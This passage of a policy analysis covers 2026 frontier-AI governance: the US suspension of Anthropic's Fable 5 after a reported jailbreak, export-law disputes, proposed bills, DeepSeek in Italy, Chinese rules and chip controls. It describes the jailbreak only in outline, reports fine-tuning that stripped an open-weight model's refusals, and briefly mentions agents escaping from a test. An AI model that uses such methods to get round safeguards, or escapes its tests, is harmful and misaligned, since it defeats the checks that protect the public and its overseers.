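The order also restricted internal deployment, because it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States. The EU AI Act may not cover internal use at all, and California's law only requires companies to assess and report the risks of such use. If a third of the engineers at the hypothetical San Francisco laboratory were foreign nationals without permanent residence, a similar order would stop them from using the stronger model. It would also cut off the customers in Paris and Singapore. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that such a ban might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

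On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a second letter. The letter allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed offline, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, though only for government-approved users.

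The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after adding a new classifier to Fable. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported method of getting around Fable's safeguards in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Competing accounts of the motive

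David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. He said the jailbreak affected the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

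The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. At a hearing in July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler about this report. Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. He would neither confirm nor deny the report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026).

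Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

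Some also suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order.

The outcome fits the government's account better than the theory that it was punishing Anthropic. The government lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the technique described in Amazon's report. While the controls were in place, it also asked OpenAI to limit a release, so Anthropic was not its only concern. Hegseth's comment shows hostility within the administration, but a different department sent the letter.

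The response may still have been disproportionate. If weaker models could do the same things, taking Fable offline did little to stop hackers. Those test results come from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, but the government's letter contained no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

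### Is using a model an export?

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country, but they also cover some transfers within it. If an engineer in California gives controlled technical plans to a colleague from India who is not a permanent resident, the law can treat this as an export to India, called a "deemed export". The rule applies to the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person.

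Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told Congress that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that no interagency review had taken place in Anthropic's case.

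Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when an export might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those services. But it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

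A more basic problem is that customers who use a hosted model never receive it. They send questions and get answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology, since the customer sees neither the weights nor the source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

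Commerce could argue that access to a model gives away some of its abilities. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the essay in the Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule does not cover giving someone the running version, even though the source code can sometimes be reconstructed from it.

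Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests another argument. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore count as technology. This argument fits dangerous answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole, including their answers on harmless topics such as cooking. Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible legal framework, but could justify a complete ban on foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

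Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning behind the controls could extend to many other cloud services, especially security tools that hackers could also use. A company that receives a similar letter can challenge it in court, but risks criminal penalties if it ignores the letter while waiting for a ruling.

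### Testing by request

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news", and the company described it as a short-term step towards wider access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

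When Anthropic got its models back, it promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help with the testing. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and supply computing power for government research. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

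The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force, the SI Force, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

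*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing because the government decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. Kessler's testimony supports this argument. When a congressman questioned whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

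No law required OpenAI to get permission for GPT-5.6, however, and a developer with a less capable model might never hear from the government. A normal licensing system also tells companies what they have to prove and gives them a licence they can rely on. Leading developers now have to wait for approval, as they would under licensing, but without those benefits. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the June order voluntary "in form" but noted how much machinery it set up, including the NSA's classified tests.

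### The case for speed, and its cost

The Commerce Department took two models offline in one evening. The EU's AI Office spent its first four months of enforcement asking OpenAI and Anthropic questions, and the Commission took almost two years to fine X under an older law. The EU has to show that a company has broken a rule before fining it, whereas Commerce created the rule in its letter and did not have to show that Anthropic had broken anything. Commerce also had jurisdiction over Anthropic's offices, staff and servers, which the EU lacks.

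There is a good security argument for acting this quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable uses the same underlying model, so a serious jailbreak could give the public those abilities. Attackers could use a jailbreak method within hours once it circulates online, whereas public consultation on a new rule takes months and might reveal the method to more attackers. A mistaken suspension is also easier to reverse than a successful attack on a power grid. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

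But the argument justifies a short emergency suspension better than it justifies what Commerce did. An emergency power can still have a published standard, a deadline for giving reasons and a quick appeal, but Anthropic received none of these. Without a standard, other developers could not tell which flaws would lead to a similar letter. Anthropic said that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

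Members of Congress made related objections. House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the wider AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone.

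A government could also use unequal treatment to reward its friends. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a government that lets one political party, but not the other, use a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework the public might not find out if it did.

American allies also lost access to Mythos, which many of their governments were already using to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country that relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "baffling" at a time when the administration was willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire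 to Licensing* (2026) warned that restricting American models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad.

Commerce could have spared many allies by exempting named governments from the start, as it did for American organisations two weeks later. But a government that wants to stop a dangerous model from spreading will always disrupt some legitimate users, so the harm to allies does not show that the decision was wrong. Commerce's failure to give reasons is harder to defend, because without them nobody else could judge whether the harm was justified.

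### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the export case, the government wanted stronger safeguards than Anthropic had provided, but in an earlier dispute it had objected to limits that Anthropic wanted to keep. While negotiating a contract to supply AI for the military's classified systems, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of defence work. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the next day.

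Rozenshtein calls the attempt to apply this label "legally dubious". Anthropic challenged it in court, and the administration was still fighting for the designation in federal courts in August 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. Hegseth linked the two disputes after the export order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic.

The government has also tried to limit what developers can do after they supply a model to the military. A presidential memorandum in early June told national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement is reasonable because soldiers might need the system during an operation, but it could also stop a developer from withdrawing a military model after discovering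 that it was unsafe. Just Security observes that a week later the government made Anthropic disable its models for allies, the kind of action the memorandum was meant to prevent companies from taking against the United States.

The Pentagon can argue that it should set its own limits because elected governments, not companies, normally decide how armed forces operate, and a contractor's private policy has no democratic mandate. Anthropic can answer that a supplier is free to refuse a contract. The designation would penalize Anthropic beyond the loss of that contract. A company that needs the administration's goodwill to release its next model also has another reason to give way.

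### Who could stop a release, and on what proof?

Anthropic accepted government control over releases in principle. Two days before the order, Dario Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment found "unacceptable risks". On 12 June, the company repeated that the government should have this power, under a fair and transparent process set by statute.

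By early December, Congress had three main bills to consider. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much the government would have to show before blocking a model.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version from July, which required audits and incident reports and set uniform national standards to avoid differing state laws. The revised bill does not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill.

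Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, not the government, would check the models under both this bill and the FRONTIER Act.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

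Anthropic privately circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

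| Measure | Who could stop a release | On what proof |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter | Commerce Secretary | None that the department had to publish |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Federal government | That the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standard to test it against |
| MONITOR Act | Federal government, by withholding approval | None at first, because the developer has to obtain approval |
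| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce Secretary | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous, or poses a serious and immediate danger in an emergency |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court, at the government's request | That the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

These differences would have mattered in the Fable case. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator might well have approved Fable before its launch, since thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. After Amazon's report, the regulator would have had to decide whether to withdraw that approval. Under the SAFE AI Act's emergency power, the result would depend on whose account of the jailbreak was right. The danger was serious and immediate if Sacks was right about a cyber weapon, but neither serious nor immediate if Anthropic's tests were right.

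Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably have lost, because a few minor software flaws that other models could also find are not an imminent catastrophe. That would have protected Anthropic's customers from an unnecessary shutdown, but the same standard could prevent the government from acting on a real danger until very late. This standard is also much harder to meet than the "unacceptable risks" in Amodei's essay four months earlier.

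The SAFE AI Act would also cover development as well as release. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them, and to keep humans in charge of research. Hashim and colleagues believe this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. That would directly limit what companies train, which no law described so far does. But most of the act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

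The bills' chances are uncertain. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and any bill that has not passed lapses when a new Congress begins in January 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Even if one of these proposals passes, Commerce could bypass its standards with another export letter, unless Congress also limits that power or a court rules that using a hosted model is not an export.

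## Open-weight models and developers beyond a regulator's reach

The Commerce Department could force Anthropic to take two models offline because Anthropic ran them on its own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch the model off. The best open-weight models now come from China, where American and European regulators have no power to inspect offices or question staff.

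### Italy and DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It put the weights online under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Millions of people downloaded its chatbot app within days, and on 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company how it handled personal data.

DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. It had removed its app from Italian app stores and argued that EU data protection law did not apply to it, according to the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The Garante's press statement, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), calls this answer "entirely unsatisfactory". On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. D'Ottavio's *The Garante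 imposes a definitive limitation* explains that the authority found that EU law did apply, including the duty to appoint a representative in the EU.

DeepSeek had already withdrawn its app before the order, although news reports described this as Italy blocking DeepSeek. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the chatbot's website was still reachable from Italy and that some people who had already installed the app continued to get answers. The order concerned data that Italians sent to DeepSeek, so it did not affect the weights. A hospital in Milan that ran R1 on its own servers would send no data to DeepSeek.

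DeepSeek was more cooperative with a second Italian regulator. In June 2025 the competition authority, the AGCM, began investigating whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. DeepSeek had no offices outside China, but it hired European lawyers and submitted three sets of proposals. It agreed to show warnings and terms in Italian, train its staff in Italian consumer law and try to reduce such errors. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that the company risked a fine of up to €10 million if it broke these commitments.

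The AGCM accepted the commitments in December 2025 and gave DeepSeek 90 days to carry them out, according to PPC Land. By April 2026, Italian users had a permanent warning below the chat window (AGCM, 2026). ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice centre, writes that DeepSeek's service returned after the company also made data protection commitments, though the Garante is not known to have lifted its order.

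Within a year, DeepSeek went from denying that it operated in Italy to planning a version of its chatbot for Italians. A regulator can therefore influence a company with no local office if the company wants local customers. However, DeepSeek's commitments were mostly about what it told users. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that interface changes were relatively easy but technical improvements were harder to guarantee. Neither authority relied on the AI Act. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) notes that the Act would not have required DeepSeek to warn users about hallucinations.

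### What a recall can reach

The AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system, which means stopping its further supply, and recalling it, which means getting it back or disabling it. A company that hosts its own model can do both. But if the European Commission found that an open-weight model from China could help people attack power grids, it could try four measures, each aimed at different people.

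| Measure | What it stops | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| The developer closes its app and website to Europeans | Most use of the developer's own service | Every downloaded copy, and access through connections that hide a user's location |
| Websites that host the weights delete them | New downloads from those sites | Copies on other sites, including adapted versions with new names |
| Cloud companies stop offering the model | Use by customers who rent access | Copies on private machines |
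| The EU forbids businesses to use the model | Use by businesses that know they have it and obey the law | Use by criminals, by businesses unaware that they have it, and by anyone outside the EU |

Some measures require the cooperation of one company, while others may require regulators to find thousands of users. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner tried to act through intermediaries by reporting DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Regulators can easily identify app stores and large cloud companies, but private copies of a model are harder to find.

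Even a business may not know which model it is using. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI in Beijing. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

A developer also cannot fix copies that other people have. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable before putting it back online, but a user of downloaded weights can ignore a new version or remove the protections from the old one. In one test, the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, refused about 95% of dangerous requests before changes costing an estimated $4,400, and between 3% and 6% afterward. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) takes these figures from a congressional report.

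That report, from the chairmen of two House committees, also describes attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A recall would not have stopped the attacker from using the model.

A ban could still reduce ordinary commercial use, since most businesses obey the law. But a government that wants to keep a dangerous open-weight model away from criminals has to act before the developer publishes it. Only the Chinese government has direct authority over Chinese developers at that point.

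### The AI Act and Chinese developers

Under the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source models, their developers also don't have to appoint an EU representative. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

DeepSeek's early models appear to fall below that threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter the model uses on each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

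6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training compute was about a third of the threshold. A model that used three times as many parameters per token and trained on twice as much text would need six times the compute, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and would lose the exemption. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). That is about four times V3's total, so K3 may well be above the threshold. The total is not enough to confirm this, because models of this kind typically use only some of their parameters for each token.

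A model does not count as open source under the Commission's guidelines if large commercial users need a separate licence. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require one, so the developers of those models could have the full set of duties even if anyone can download the weights.

The Commission's first list of companies that had signed the Code of Practice, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers, and none is publicly known to have signed since. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have appointed a representative under the AI Act either, although the Act has no public register of these appointments. In August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers around the world. The Commission has not said whether any Chinese companies received one or replied.

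If a Chinese developer ignored a fine, the EU would struggle to collect it unless the company had assets in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans counts as the model's provider. A start-up in Paris could then be responsible for summarising training data it had never seen. This gives the AI Office a company it can reach, but it puts the burden on the European customer and does not limit the developer's decisions.

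### What Beijing requires

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, two years before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Its Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, regulators review such models before companies launch them. By the end of March 2025, companies had registered 346 generative AI services.

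The assessment focuses on what a model will and won't output. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, developers need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. They test the model on a random sample of at least 300, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of acceptable questions, so a model that refuses everything would fail.

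Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Text, images, audio and video that might mislead people need a label that users can see or hear, and files need a hidden label in their metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels.

Chinese authorities enforce these rules. In 2024 regulators in Chongqing suspended an AI writing website's text generator for 15 days because of inadequate content controls. In the first stage of a national campaign in 2025, the Cyberspace Administration took action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and small programs inside other apps. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can demand an explanation of a model's training data and algorithms, and can suspend a service if a company refuses to correct a violation.

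| Decision | What Beijing controls | What it mostly leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | Training data must come from lawful sources | How large and capable a model to build |
| What to use internally | Little specific to generative AI | How staff use models that the company does not offer to the public |
| What to release | Public services in China need official review | Whether to publish weights for users abroad |
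| What to disclose | Labels for the public, and answers to regulators | Whether to publish safety tests or report dangerous capabilities |

China controls release more strictly than the EU, where a launch needs no official approval. But Chinese reviewers mainly look for different dangers, so a model could pass the required tests by refusing to discuss banned political subjects and still be good at hacking. A national safety framework published in 2025 does discuss loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary.

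Chinese rules may affect other countries through open model weights. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* describes a congressional finding that DeepSeek alters its answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. An American company that downloads a Chinese model may get some of this behavior with it, though the company can try to remove it with further training.

Beijing's policy on open weights could also change. The government has encouraged an open-source AI industry with "international influence", but it has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Such a limit could stop foreigners from getting new models, but they would keep the ones they had already downloaded.

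### How American companies use Chinese models

The November 2026 report by the House chairmen, both Republicans, found that Chinese models made up 41% of the previous year's downloads from the leading website for open models. Downloads measure interest more than use, because one company may download a model many times while another downloads it once and serves millions of customers. Fortune (2026) reports that among businesses that buy AI and use the payments company Ramp, 6.1% paid for platforms offering open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Those platforms also offer models from countries other than China, and the figure leaves out businesses that run a free model on their own machines.

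The three companies that the chairmen examined give a better idea of what American businesses do with the models:

- Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
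- Anysphere used Moonshot's model as the base for its own flagship product.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb runs its models on American servers, so little or no customer data goes to China. Other Western companies, including Siemens, have experimented with Chinese models, and the start-up Lindy reportedly replaced Anthropic's tools with DeepSeek's (Fortune, 2026).

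US companies use Chinese open-weight models mainly for their price, their quality and the freedom to adapt them. In the latest independent ranking that the chairmen reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen want the United States to develop its own alternative. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to create an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers can see which models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

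American law does not generally forbid businesses to use these models, but in October 2026 the government told civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026). China's government, like the American government, objects when a foreign government restricts its companies. Its commerce ministry said that the order broke an understanding between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, Blasting News' *Cina* (2026) reports.

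DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. That weakens the chairmen's comparison with Huawei, whose equipment American telephone companies had to physically remove at a cost of billions of dollars. The comparison is stronger for companies that don't know they are using a Chinese model.

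In the report's most serious finding, from September 2026, an American developer concluded that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Withholding Mythos Preview had kept that ability from the public for only about five months. Defenders could use that time to fix their software, but neither Anthropic nor the US government could extend it by controlling Anthropic's models alone.

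### Control through chips

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in April 2026 that China could not yet make leading AI chips at the scale and quality it needed, so its developers relied partly on computing power abroad. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries.

Moonshot became the best-known example. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused it of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training, and of copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable through distillation, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a later Bloomberg report on a contract for 32 servers with banned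 chips, which Moonshot disputes. The company also reportedly sought remote access to chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau closed much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to give "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out these terms.

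The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance, a score based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. The limit is 12 million for one data centre or a group of linked ones. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, they could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, somewhat less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for research and small models, but training a leading model would take much longer unless the company spread the work over several unconnected data centres.

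The effects on Moonshot began that week, when it abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If it loses all foreign computing power, Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

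This is strong evidence that chips give the United States influence over what a Chinese developer trains. But the delay is so far only a forecast from unnamed insiders, and chips are not the only constraint. Zhipu missed its November target for a new flagship model partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The same month, it released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. A March 2026 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, quoted by The News, found that open models help Chinese developers "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints".

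Chip controls are also a blunt way to make AI safer, because the rule would treat Moonshot the same whether it tested its next model thoroughly or not at all. The controls slow future training but do not affect models that people have already downloaded. In the same rule, the bureau removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had introduced, so its controls on AI developers now depend more on hardware. Licences could in principle include safety conditions, and some treaty proposals would use chips to check whether countries were complying.

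### Would strict rules only move the work?

Opponents of strict rules argue that AI development will move to countries with weaker ones. Chinese developers are good evidence for this, though they moved their computing rather than their headquarters. When they could not buy the best chips at home, they looked for them in Southeast Asia and Europe. The US government took years to respond with a rule based on the customer's nationality instead of the chip's location.

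That rule also makes it harder for an American developer to leave. Suppose the hypothetical San Francisco laboratory moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape American regulation. Advanced chips sent to Singapore now need an export licence, with an exception for companies that have an American parent. The laboratory could lose that exception and need Washington's permission for its next chips. It would still have to follow the AI Act if it sold its models in Paris.

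Developers' need for market access also limits how far they can escape rules by relocating. DeepSeek could ignore Italian law by giving up its Italian customers, but it chose to negotiate. A developer that releases its weights for free loses less by leaving a market, because people there can still download its models. Such developers therefore have the least incentive to comply, and their models are also the hardest to recall.

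Customers can also switch to a foreign model without any developer moving. American businesses have done so mainly to save money, when no US law set general safety standards for releasing a model, so this is weak evidence that regulation drives users away. But a rule that raised the price of American models or delayed them would give businesses another reason to switch. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, a rule that held back an American model for a year would keep its abilities from the public for only about seven months, because Chinese developers would then have caught up. The rule could do more about dangers inside the American laboratory, such as agents escaping from a test, because those don't depend on when a competitor catches up.

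Skilled staff can move more easily than data centres, but governments can restrict their movement too. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in California after its frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, but that law's duties are light, so their decision to stay is weak evidence of how they would respond to a much stricter one.

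Smaller companies can move more easily. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. After Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal, so the move had not put Manus beyond Beijing's influence.

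## Proposals for a binding global agreement

The AI Act, California's law and American export controls each apply to only some frontier developers. An agreement that included both the United States and China could cover nearly all of them. It would also address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause, which was that competitors might continue with weaker protections. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Governments had not done so by early December 2026, though they had several proposals to consider.

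### From mandatory testing to a halt

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is backed by more governments than any other proposal. It appeared on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered at the UN, and lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France are not on the list.

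The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They want UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. If governments made the testing compulsory, a company could no longer decide alone whether to test a model or let outsiders examine it. But the statement is not binding, and it includes no proposal for who could stop a release after a bad result.

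*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in a Paris declaration to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to alert others when something serious goes wrong.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN on 26 September that countries should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, compares the proposal to the UN's climate convention. Balakrishnan wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He thought it "too late to call for a halt" because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Judging by the Council of Europe's framework convention, a UN one would probably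 take no decisions away from companies at first, because the specific limits would come in later agreements.

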